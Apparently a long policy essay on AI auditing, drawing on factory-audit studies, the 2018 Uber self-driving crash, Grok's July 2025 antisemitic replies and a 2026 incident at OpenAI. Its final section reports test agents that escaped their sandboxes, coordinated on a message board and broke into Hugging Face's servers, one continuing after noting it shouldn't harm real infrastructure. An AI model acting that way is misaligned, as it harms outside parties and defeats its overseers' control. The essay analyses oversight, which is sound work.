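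Inspections therefore probably prevent some injuries, though not most. These inspectors worked for a government that could fine employers, so the results are weaker evidence about auditors who can only write a report.

### A safety certificate, and the sites that apply for it

The closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety that became the basis for ISO 45001. It required an organisation to have certain procedures, not to achieve a particular injury rate.

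Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification bodies' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. According to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, they studied roughly 300 certified sites. They found that sites seeking the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, a selection effect that would exist even if certification changed nothing.

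If certified sites are safer only because safer sites volunteer, the certificate can still help a customer who wants to know which supplier is safer. But a legislator considering making it compulsory needs to know whether certification itself makes sites safer, because forcing dangerous sites to get certified won't turn them into the kind of site that volunteers.

To estimate this, Viswanathan and colleagues used propensity score matching and a difference-in-differences comparison:

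1. From what they know about each site, researchers estimate the probability that it would seek certification. This is its propensity score.
2. They match each certified site with uncertified sites that have similar scores.
3. They compare how injuries changed in the two groups over the same period.

Suppose two similar warehouses each have 12 injuries a year, and only one gets certified. A few years later, the certified warehouse has 8 injuries a year and the other has 10. The certified warehouse would probably have had 10 without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is a reduction from 10 to 8, or 20%, rather than the full one-third fall from 12.

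Viswanathan and colleagues found the same reduction in total injuries and illnesses. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

Matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. If the first warehouse hired a manager who cared a lot about safety, that manager might both apply for the certificate and reduce injuries. The researchers could then mistake the manager's work for the effect of the certificate.

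*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* is less favourable. It compared certified workplaces with 12,297 uncertified ones. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification. At a three-year follow-up the risk was 15% lower, so there was almost no further improvement. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for certification, which would be a real benefit of it.

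Voluntary schemes can also look effective by chance. Levine describes a US programme that admits only employers with below-average injury rates. If 100 average firms adopt the programme's safety methods and the methods do nothing, some firms will still have fewer injuries after two years by luck. Only those firms can join, so every member will appear to have improved. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a performance threshold, so this exact problem doesn't apply, but something similar could happen if companies that struggle with the standard give up before the audit.

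Both studies of OHSAS 18001 found that certified sites were already safer before certification. Their results differ on whether certification made the sites any safer, and the plausible effects range from none to a reduction of about a fifth. Likewise, an AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be more careful than one without, but that wouldn't show that certification made it more careful.

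### Ali Enterprises, certified three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. The factory had a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. The Italian certification body RINA had issued it on 20 August, 22 days before the fire, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the organisation responsible for the standard.

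Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* reports that two inspectors had visited the factory and certified that it met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety. When a fire later broke out, barred windows and a single open exit made it much harder to escape. Some workers jumped from the upper floors, and many others died from smoke and heat.

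The certificate covered health and safety at the factory that burned, and the inspectors came before the fire, so the doubt is about the audit itself. The law didn't require inspectors at PIP, the breast implant maker, to open an implant, but a health and safety audit should include the exits. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes an SA8000 audit as one of policies, procedures and documentation, so the inspectors may have relied too heavily on paperwork. Alternatively, the doors may have been open on the day they came.

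The certificate may also have helped the owners, whose lawyer used it in their defence, according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer. X later cited a favourable audit to the European Commission in much the same way.

Survivors and campaign groups filed a complaint against RINA in 2018 with an Italian government office that mediates disputes about multinational companies. Just Style (2018) reported that RINA defended its actions. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits. The campaign group supported the complaint, so its account is not neutral.

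One disaster doesn't contradict the finding that certified sites have fewer injuries on average. The OHSAS study concerned a different standard in a different country, and it counted mostly ordinary injuries, such as strains and falls. Fires that kill hundreds of people are so rare that a study of 300 sites would probably include none. Certification could therefore prevent many ordinary injuries without correcting hazards like the locked door.

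### What carries over to AI

The lesson about who pays the auditor applies best to AI, because it concerns the auditor's income more than the technology. Duflo and colleagues believe that the same problem exists in every third-party audit market. It may be less severe where a few well-known firms have reputations to protect, though Duflo and colleagues note that reputation hasn't been enough in American finance. An AI audit that costs a million dollars is also less likely to be fabricated than a factory audit priced below the cost of the laboratory tests it requires.

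Backchecks would be fairly easy to adapt to AI audits. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests without telling the auditor which ones. In one respect this would be easier than in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions change by the hour, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested.

**Measurable outcomes.** Gujarat's backchecks worked because a dust reading is a number with a legal limit. AI auditors could also check some numbers, such as how many alerts an operator's staff answered last month and how quickly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many conflicts between a system's components remain undiscovered. These studies measured pollution and injuries, which monitoring is supposed to reduce, but not whether employers began to monitor continuously.

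A textile plant will usually have the same boiler next month, so an auditor's reading stays useful for a while. The reductions in pollution lasted six months and the fall in injuries lasted five years, but an AI audit's effects may fade sooner because AI systems can change much faster.

The experiments are better evidence that checks can reduce familiar hazards than that they can discover new ones. Inspectors have known for over a century that factories need working exits, and the auditors in Gujarat had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. An AI auditor may face a hazard that nobody has described yet, such as two harmless instructions that conflict only in an unusual conversation. The experiments are weaker still as evidence about the catastrophes that the Illinois audit covers, just as a study of ordinary injuries can't show whether certificates prevent deadly fires.

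Random assignment requires a pool of competent auditors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, and the engineering colleges already had the skills to check their work. Frontier AI has few competent auditors, and assigning an unqualified one at random would be worse than letting the developer choose a good one.

The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. Under the Illinois act, a developer can legally ignore its auditor's recommendations, so even an honest and competent auditor would have less influence than one in Gujarat.

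There are too few frontier AI companies, perhaps half a dozen, for a randomised trial of their audits. But New York City has thousands of employers, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a few hundred certificate holders and will probably attract many more applicants. The city or an accreditation organisation could assign auditors to a random half of them, backcheck the results, and learn within a couple of years whether AI auditors also report differently when the client can't choose them.

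## The 2018 Uber crash: two braking systems and a safety driver who stopped watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash was the first fatal one involving a self-driving car under development with a human monitor on board, according to NTSB (2023).

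The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
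| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking for one second |
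| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and it kept changing the label it gave her. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After most new labels, it therefore treated Herzberg as a new object that wasn't moving, although she was walking across the road. The labelling and prediction components each worked as designed, but together they couldn't follow her.

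Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though its training programme taught safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers. Drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Anyone who compared the training plan with the software design could have spotted the contradiction.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software paused while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Nothing alerted the driver when the pause began, and the car travelled about 60 feet before it ended. After the pause, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less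 severe.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. The driver looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

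### Why Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize between the two systems if both sent braking commands.

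The engineers therefore knew about the conflict and resolved it by removing a safeguard. That can be reasonable if something else provides the same protection. The table compares Volvo's simulation of the crash with what Uber's system did.

| | Volvo's system, simulated | Uber's system, in the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning to the driver | 2.5 seconds before impact | 0.2 seconds before impact |
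| Automatic braking | From 1.4 seconds before impact | None for one second, then a plan to slow gradually |
| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision | Yes | No |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

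A better solution was possible. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should take priority, so Volvo's braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove.

If an auditor had asked only whether Uber had looked for conflicts between the two braking systems, Uber could truthfully have said yes. It would have been more useful to ask what now did the job of the safeguard Uber had removed, because that job had fallen mostly to the safety driver.

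### One driver, and recordings that managers rarely watched

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made logging easier, and it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. That driver had more to do and no colleague in the car who might object to phone use. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

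People tend to pay less attention to a machine the more reliably it works, which researchers call automation complacency. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the final trip, the driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

Each car had a camera pointed at the driver. Uber said managers spot-checked the recordings, but it couldn't document how often and admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers still found 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this driver's recordings before the crash. The cameras recorded continuously, but nobody had to watch the recordings and act on them, so drivers weren't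 continuously monitored.

Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. The group lacked a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training of the kind that airlines use.

### The rules, and what the Board asked for

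The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no safety standards for automated driving. It didn't require emergency braking in ordinary cars either, so Uber broke no federal standard by turning off Volvo's system. In 2017, NHTSA listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to publish voluntary self-assessments covering them, which it didn't evaluate. It only encouraged developers "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' attention.

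By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 had a permit to test in California. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash.

Arizona required even less. From March 2018, developers had to send the state a written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone in its test cars, so it didn't have to send anything.

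The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and judge whether each developer had adequate safeguards, including monitoring its safety drivers. It asked Arizona to require every developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

NHTSA (2020) declined to require the reports, saying that developers hadn't agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety. Trade associations later made a similar argument against the Illinois audit. The argument has some merit for software, since even the NTSB accepts that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop. But even without such a measure, a reviewer can ask how many people are in the car or who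 watches the recordings.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash and later set up an institute to research automated vehicles. But the state had not introduced the recommended reviews when the NTSB published its 2019 report. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response and the two to NHTSA as having received an unacceptable response.

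### Would a management-system certificate have helped?

ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist in 2018, but suppose Uber had held an equivalent certificate. The first of the five questions is about scope, which Uber would have chosen itself, so it could have left out road testing. If it had included road testing, the answers to the other four questions would be mixed.

Uber had no safety plan and would have struggled to meet the standard's criteria, so applying them would have exposed some of its organisational problems. The duty to look for similar problems after finding a breach could have helped most. After 18 drivers had broken the phone ban, an auditor could reasonably have asked why Uber hadn't checked its other drivers.

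But the standard wouldn't have required a second driver or working emergency braking. If Uber had documented its reasons for turning off Volvo's system and a manager had accepted the remaining risk, an auditor might have found nothing wrong.

Uber removed the second driver about five months before the crash, so a yearly surveillance audit could easily have missed the change. Any competent auditor could have noticed that nobody was in charge of safety, but only an engineer could have judged the one-second pause. Uber would have had to correct any nonconformities to keep its certificate, but it could have given up the certificate and continued testing.

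NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* is more optimistic about safety management systems, stating that one "would have addressed all the issues" that made Uber's testing risky. TTNews reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged other developers to adopt one too, telling them, "You do not have to have the crash first." Such a system would probably have made someone responsible for reviewing the recordings, but studies of workplace safety certificates have had results too mixed to justify the NTSB's level of confidence. Uber also expected to need four to five years to implement its system fully.

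### Would a required audit have helped?

If Arizona had required an outside audit before any testing on public roads, using the criteria the NTSB later recommended, the audit would have covered both the test cars and the problem of inattentive drivers. The state could then have refused a permit until Uber fixed the problems.

An audit before Uber's first tests in Arizona would have examined cars carrying two people and might well have approved them. Uber later removed the second person. The audit would have prevented this only if the permit had specified how many people each car needed, or if the change had triggered another review, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for AI companies.

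Pennsylvania took the second approach in July 2018. Its guidance asks developers that test above 25 miles per hour to use two people or give a single driver enhanced training. The permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for one. Officials asked every applicant for more documents or explanations before granting approval, which suggests that reviewers can find gaps in applicants' plans. However, Pennsylvania wrote its guidance with the Tempe crash in mind, and the NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has measured how well state rules work.

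Uber's response to the crash gives some idea of what an auditor could have found. The company commissioned an outside review, which recommended periodic, unannounced checks on drivers. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber had:

- put a second person back in each car;
- installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor;
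- kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking on;
- removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften a collision;
- changed the software to expect jaywalkers and remember an object's past positions when its label changes;
- created a separate safety department.

Before the crash, an auditor could have demanded a second person in the car and regular reviews of the recordings, because Uber had already used two people and had cameras in the cars. The software changes would have been harder to demand. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash, but Uber already knew exactly what the software had to detect. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. That result doesn't show that the change would have worked at the 45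 miles per hour Uber had allowed in Tempe.

An auditor who visited the day before the crash would also have seen reassuring evidence. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit Uber's. With that record, an auditor might have accepted a single driver. The lack of regular video reviews would have been much easier to spot, since the auditor only had to ask for the records. A required audit after Uber removed the second driver would therefore probably have exposed the monitoring failure. It is less certain that the auditor would have challenged the decision on braking.

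### US requirements in 2026

The federal government still has no risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads, according to the NTSB. Developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work, but developers file these reports only after a crash.

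The Trump administration is adding some rules and relaxing others. It is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, July 2026) and has proposed ending the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new strategy for automated vehicles (Guthrie, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*, 2026). In its summary, the department promises to put safety first and to cut red tape.

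Regulators still have to consider whether emergency braking stays on when software is driving, including in cars now sold to the public. In 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford change BlueCruise, its partly automated driving system, so that it requires automatic emergency braking to be on.

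## Grok in July 2025: conflicting instructions and a promise to monitor

On 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's xAI, also owns the social network X, where users can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. When one user asked about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

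xAI then published a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. and had circumvented its review process. It made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to make sure that employees couldn't change the instructions without review.
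- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Grok had failed in similar ways earlier that year. In February, its instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. In mid-May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. So by the summer, xAI knew that a change to Grok's instructions could go live without proper review, and that Grok could produce antisemitic falsehoods.

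### Sixteen hours in July

| Pacific time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| By 7 July | xAI's published instructions tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well supported |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update adds a set of old instructions to Grok on X |
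| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI turns off Grok's replies on X |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

Many of Grok's posts on 8 July followed provocation. A troll account with a Jewish surname had mocked children who died in a flood in Texas. Grok replied that people with such surnames repeatedly appeared in "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the best person to deal with them, and recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in another thread, Grok accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the children's deaths and tagged an X account that apparently had nothing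 to do with her.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that the update unexpectedly restored "deprecated instructions", or retired ones. xAI blamed three lines in particular. The table shows how each could be harmless in one thread and harmful in another.

| Instruction, paraphrased | Thread about a football match | Thread of antisemitic posts |
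| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflect the tone and context of the post | A cheerful reply | A hateful reply |
| Answer like a human and keep it engaging | Grok joins in the joke | Grok plays along when it should refuse |
| Don't be afraid to offend politically correct people | A blunt verdict on the goalkeeper | Bigotry presented as honesty |

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The full explanation, reposted on the website *Groks instructies*, shows that the same set of instructions also told Grok to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality. Grok therefore had orders to be neutral and to match the tone of whoever it was talking to. This is the same kind of conflict as the lamp shop's, where one department wanted every complaint resolved and another banned refunds.

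Nobody outside xAI appears to have checked this account. The instructions xAI had published a few days earlier also encouraged politically incorrect claims and may have contributed. An outside auditor with access to the logs could have looked into this by checking whether similar replies began before 11 p.m. on 7 July.

### Why a few lines can change a chatbot

A system prompt is text that an operator puts ahead of every conversation to tell a model how to behave. The model processes it together with the earlier posts in the thread and the user's request, so a new line in the prompt becomes part of the input to every later reply. The model's weights, which are set in training, stay the same. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update.

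xAI stressed that the July update was independent of the underlying model, so an earlier certificate or test report on that model could have remained accurate while Grok was praising Hitler.

The weights still matter, though. In a post about Grok 4, Willison (2025) quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame the prompt, because a small change to the prompt couldn't push other models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI also had a problem with how it trained Grok, and reviewing prompts would have addressed only part of the problem. But a good test of the new prompt would have revealed the bad replies, whether the prompt or the training was more to blame.

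### Testing the prompt before release

Such a test would have had five steps:

1. Capture the complete instructions that the live system would send to the model, including any text that other software adds.
2. Collect real threads from X, with far more hostile and extremist ones than a typical sample contains.
3. Generate several replies to each thread under the old instructions and under the new ones.
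4. Compare the replies with the company's stated values. xAI says it expects Grok to be truthful and helpful, so a reply that endorses hatred or repeats a false claim would fail.
5. If the new instructions do worse, stop the release and remove lines one at a time to find the cause.

If the new instructions produced an extremist reply to 1% of hostile threads, a test of 200 replies would have an 87% chance of catching at least one, and a test of 1,000 would almost certainly catch one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the larger test would still have a 63% chance.

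The test would also be cheap. Willison gives Grok 4's price as $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. With 1,000 replies under each set of instructions and 3,000 tokens of input per reply, the input would cost $18. A person who spent 15 seconds on each reply under the new instructions would need about four hours, which is a long delay for a company that edits its prompt every day. Software could shorten it by screening the replies first and passing on only the doubtful ones.

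Outsiders had already shown that this kind of test was feasible. According to Informed Comment (2025), independent researchers got similar replies after the May incident by putting instructions about "white genocide" ahead of their questions. After the July posts, xAI ran much of the test itself. It varied the instructions to find the lines responsible, then simulated the threads that had triggered the posts to check that the problem was gone.

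xAI says it already tested changes before release. By its account, it red-teams each new model after connecting it to Grok on X and tests the system prompt against "the distribution of personas on X". If that means a representative sample of users, it may have included few extremists. The explanation also doesn't make clear whether xAI ran any of these tests on the July update, which changed code and left the model alone.

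In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers asked xAI which safety tests it completes before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process in May. An auditor with a right to see xAI's records could have checked the answers.

### Whether xAI held a certificate

Public sources don't establish whether xAI held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2025, and the available evidence is all from later. xAI's *Security* (2026), a page for customers last updated in May 2026, states that the company complies with SOC 2 Type 2, which concerns controls such as data security, not whether a chatbot's replies are hateful. Customers can see an up-to-date list of the company's certifications only after signing a confidentiality agreement. xAI now operates as SpaceXSI, whose *Trust & Security* page doesn't mention an ISO/IEC 42001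 certificate. Grok's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) dates from January 2026 and shows only a security questionnaire.

xAI does refer to the standard elsewhere. In its frontier AI framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) said that it "references" ISO/IEC 42001 and considers it in annual reviews. A company can do this without hiring a certification body, so the reference isn't evidence of a certificate.

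### A certificate, a yearly audit and a review of each change

The table applies the five questions to the July failure, assuming for the sake of argument that xAI had been subject to each check.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yearly outside audit | Review triggered by each change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the scope reach Grok on X? | Only if xAI included it | Depends on the law | Yes, if the trigger covers code that alters the prompt |
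| Did a criterion demand the missing test? | Probably not, unless xAI's own plan did | Only if the audit covered the promises made in May | Yes, if the review includes hostile threads |
| Would the check have come before the harm? | Only if auditors had visited between May and July | Unlikely | Yes |
| Would a competent reviewer have found the gap? | Perhaps | Probably, by testing the promised controls | Very likely |
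| Would xAI have had to act? | Yes, to keep the certificate | Depends on the law | Yes, if a failed test blocks the release |

The Illinois audit wouldn't have helped even if it had existed, because hateful posts fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU already required a yearly audit of X. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, a period that included the May incident and ended a week before the July update. But the auditor, BDO, didn't issue its report until 1 September, almost eight weeks after the antisemitic posts, and reached no conclusion on systemic risks.

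A review triggered by each change does best in the table, but only if the trigger catches indirect changes to the prompt. xAI had promised to review prompt changes, but the July failure came from a code update that added text to the prompt, which a rule covering only edits to the prompt file could have missed. A safer trigger would compare the full text sent to the model before and after any update and hold the release if any line differed.

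The same problem undermined the promise of openness. The independent AI researcher Willison (2025) searched xAI's published prompt history for one of the blamed lines and didn't find it, so the public couldn't have objected to that line beforehand. Willison called xAI's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

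### Would an audit after May have helped?

One view is that an outside audit soon after the May incident would have tested the controls xAI had just promised. An auditor could have tried to get a harmless change past the review, including through other software that feeds text to Grok. It could have compared the published prompt with the live one and asked who was responsible for keeping them the same. It could also have planted a test reply at 3 a.m. and timed how long the monitoring team took to respond.

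The monitoring test might have revealed the most. The bad instructions went live at about 11 p.m., but xAI reports noticing undesired replies only the next morning. Even if staff noticed them just before noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours. xAI hasn't published enough to show whether the round-the-clock team existed by then, whether it missed the first bad replies, or whether few appeared overnight. But an auditor in June could have asked who had the authority to turn Grok off and how bad its replies had to get before that person would do so.

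The opposing view, that no yearly audit can catch a change that is live for 16 hours (about 0.2% of a year), is right about the change itself. The old instructions weren't active in June, so an auditor who compared the published and live prompts then might have found that they matched. An engineer might have found the retired instructions in the code, but only through an unusually thorough search.

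However, an auditor can find a weakness in the controls meant to prevent a failure without being present when it happens. Timing is the bigger difficulty, because only 53 days passed between xAI's May statement and the July update. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 15% chance of starting in that period, and a lower chance of finishing in time for xAI to fix anything.

An audit triggered by the May incident, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for serious incidents, would have had a much better chance of catching the problem in time. The schedule would still have been tight, since the paper expects even its lightest audit to take at least a few weeks. The case therefore supports automatically testing every change and having an outside auditor check, after each serious incident, that staff can't bypass the test. xAI's promise to review changes wasn't enough on its own, because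 nobody independent checked how well the company kept it.

### What xAI changed, and what happened next

xAI deleted the old instructions, removed the code that had added them and rebuilt the surrounding system. It also reported adding more monitoring tools and pre-release processes, but its explanation gives no details of either, so outsiders can't judge whether the new processes would catch a similar update.

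Grok 4 had problems within days. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. When a user asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. Willison reports that xAI responded by changing the prompt again, and this time published the changes on GitHub. This was more open, but users had again encountered the problems before xAI fixed them.

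More serious incidents followed. People had been using Grok extensively to make nude images of women and children, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains that the case includes X's duty to send the Commission a risk assessment before it deploys Grok features with a critical impact on the platform's risks. EU law therefore already requires a review before some changes, but the company carries it out itself, and adding a few lines to a prompt probably wouldn't count as "critical".

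In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again, this time over racist and offensive posts it generated in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). This is the closest parallel to July 2025 and some evidence that xAI's fixes didn't solve the wider problem. It doesn't show that the new pre-release processes failed, because the posts may have had nothing to do with an update. The images are weaker evidence, since they involved a different feature and kind of misuse. Nobody outside the company knows how many bad changes the new processes have stopped.

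xAI's current plans leave a gap in the same place. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year. It adds that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, or when a new use or integration materially increases risk. The list doesn't mention changes to the system prompt, so xAI could decide that an update like the one on 7 July doesn't call for an evaluation.

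## OpenAI in July 2026: an incident at a company with an AI management certificate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. By then OpenAI was advertising an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and using software to monitor many of its models.

### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards turned off to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer intended to keep the agent away from the internet and other agents.

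Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

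Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

### Tasks that nobody could finish within the rules

OpenAI told each agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the test. But ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these programs could obey its instructions only by giving up, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. It had also trained the model to work with other agents, although it wanted the agents in this test to work alone.

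Suppose a locksmith tells an apprentice to open a safe with one particular pick, to stay in the workshop, and never to give up on a job. If the pick doesn't fit the safe, the apprentice has to break at least one of these instructions, and the locksmith hasn't said which matters most.

The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part.

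The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Most already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off safeguards, as Uber did when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking, but someone still had to ask what would replace them. After the incident, OpenAI tested adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Without these instructions and software, OpenAI had depended heavily on the sandbox.

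It could have noticed this conflict earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get around its restrictions instead of stopping. That attempt and the list of 198 unsolved tasks were reason enough to ask what a very persistent agent would do when it got stuck. The exact flaws that let the agents out were much harder to anticipate, because even the software's maker didn't know about some of them.

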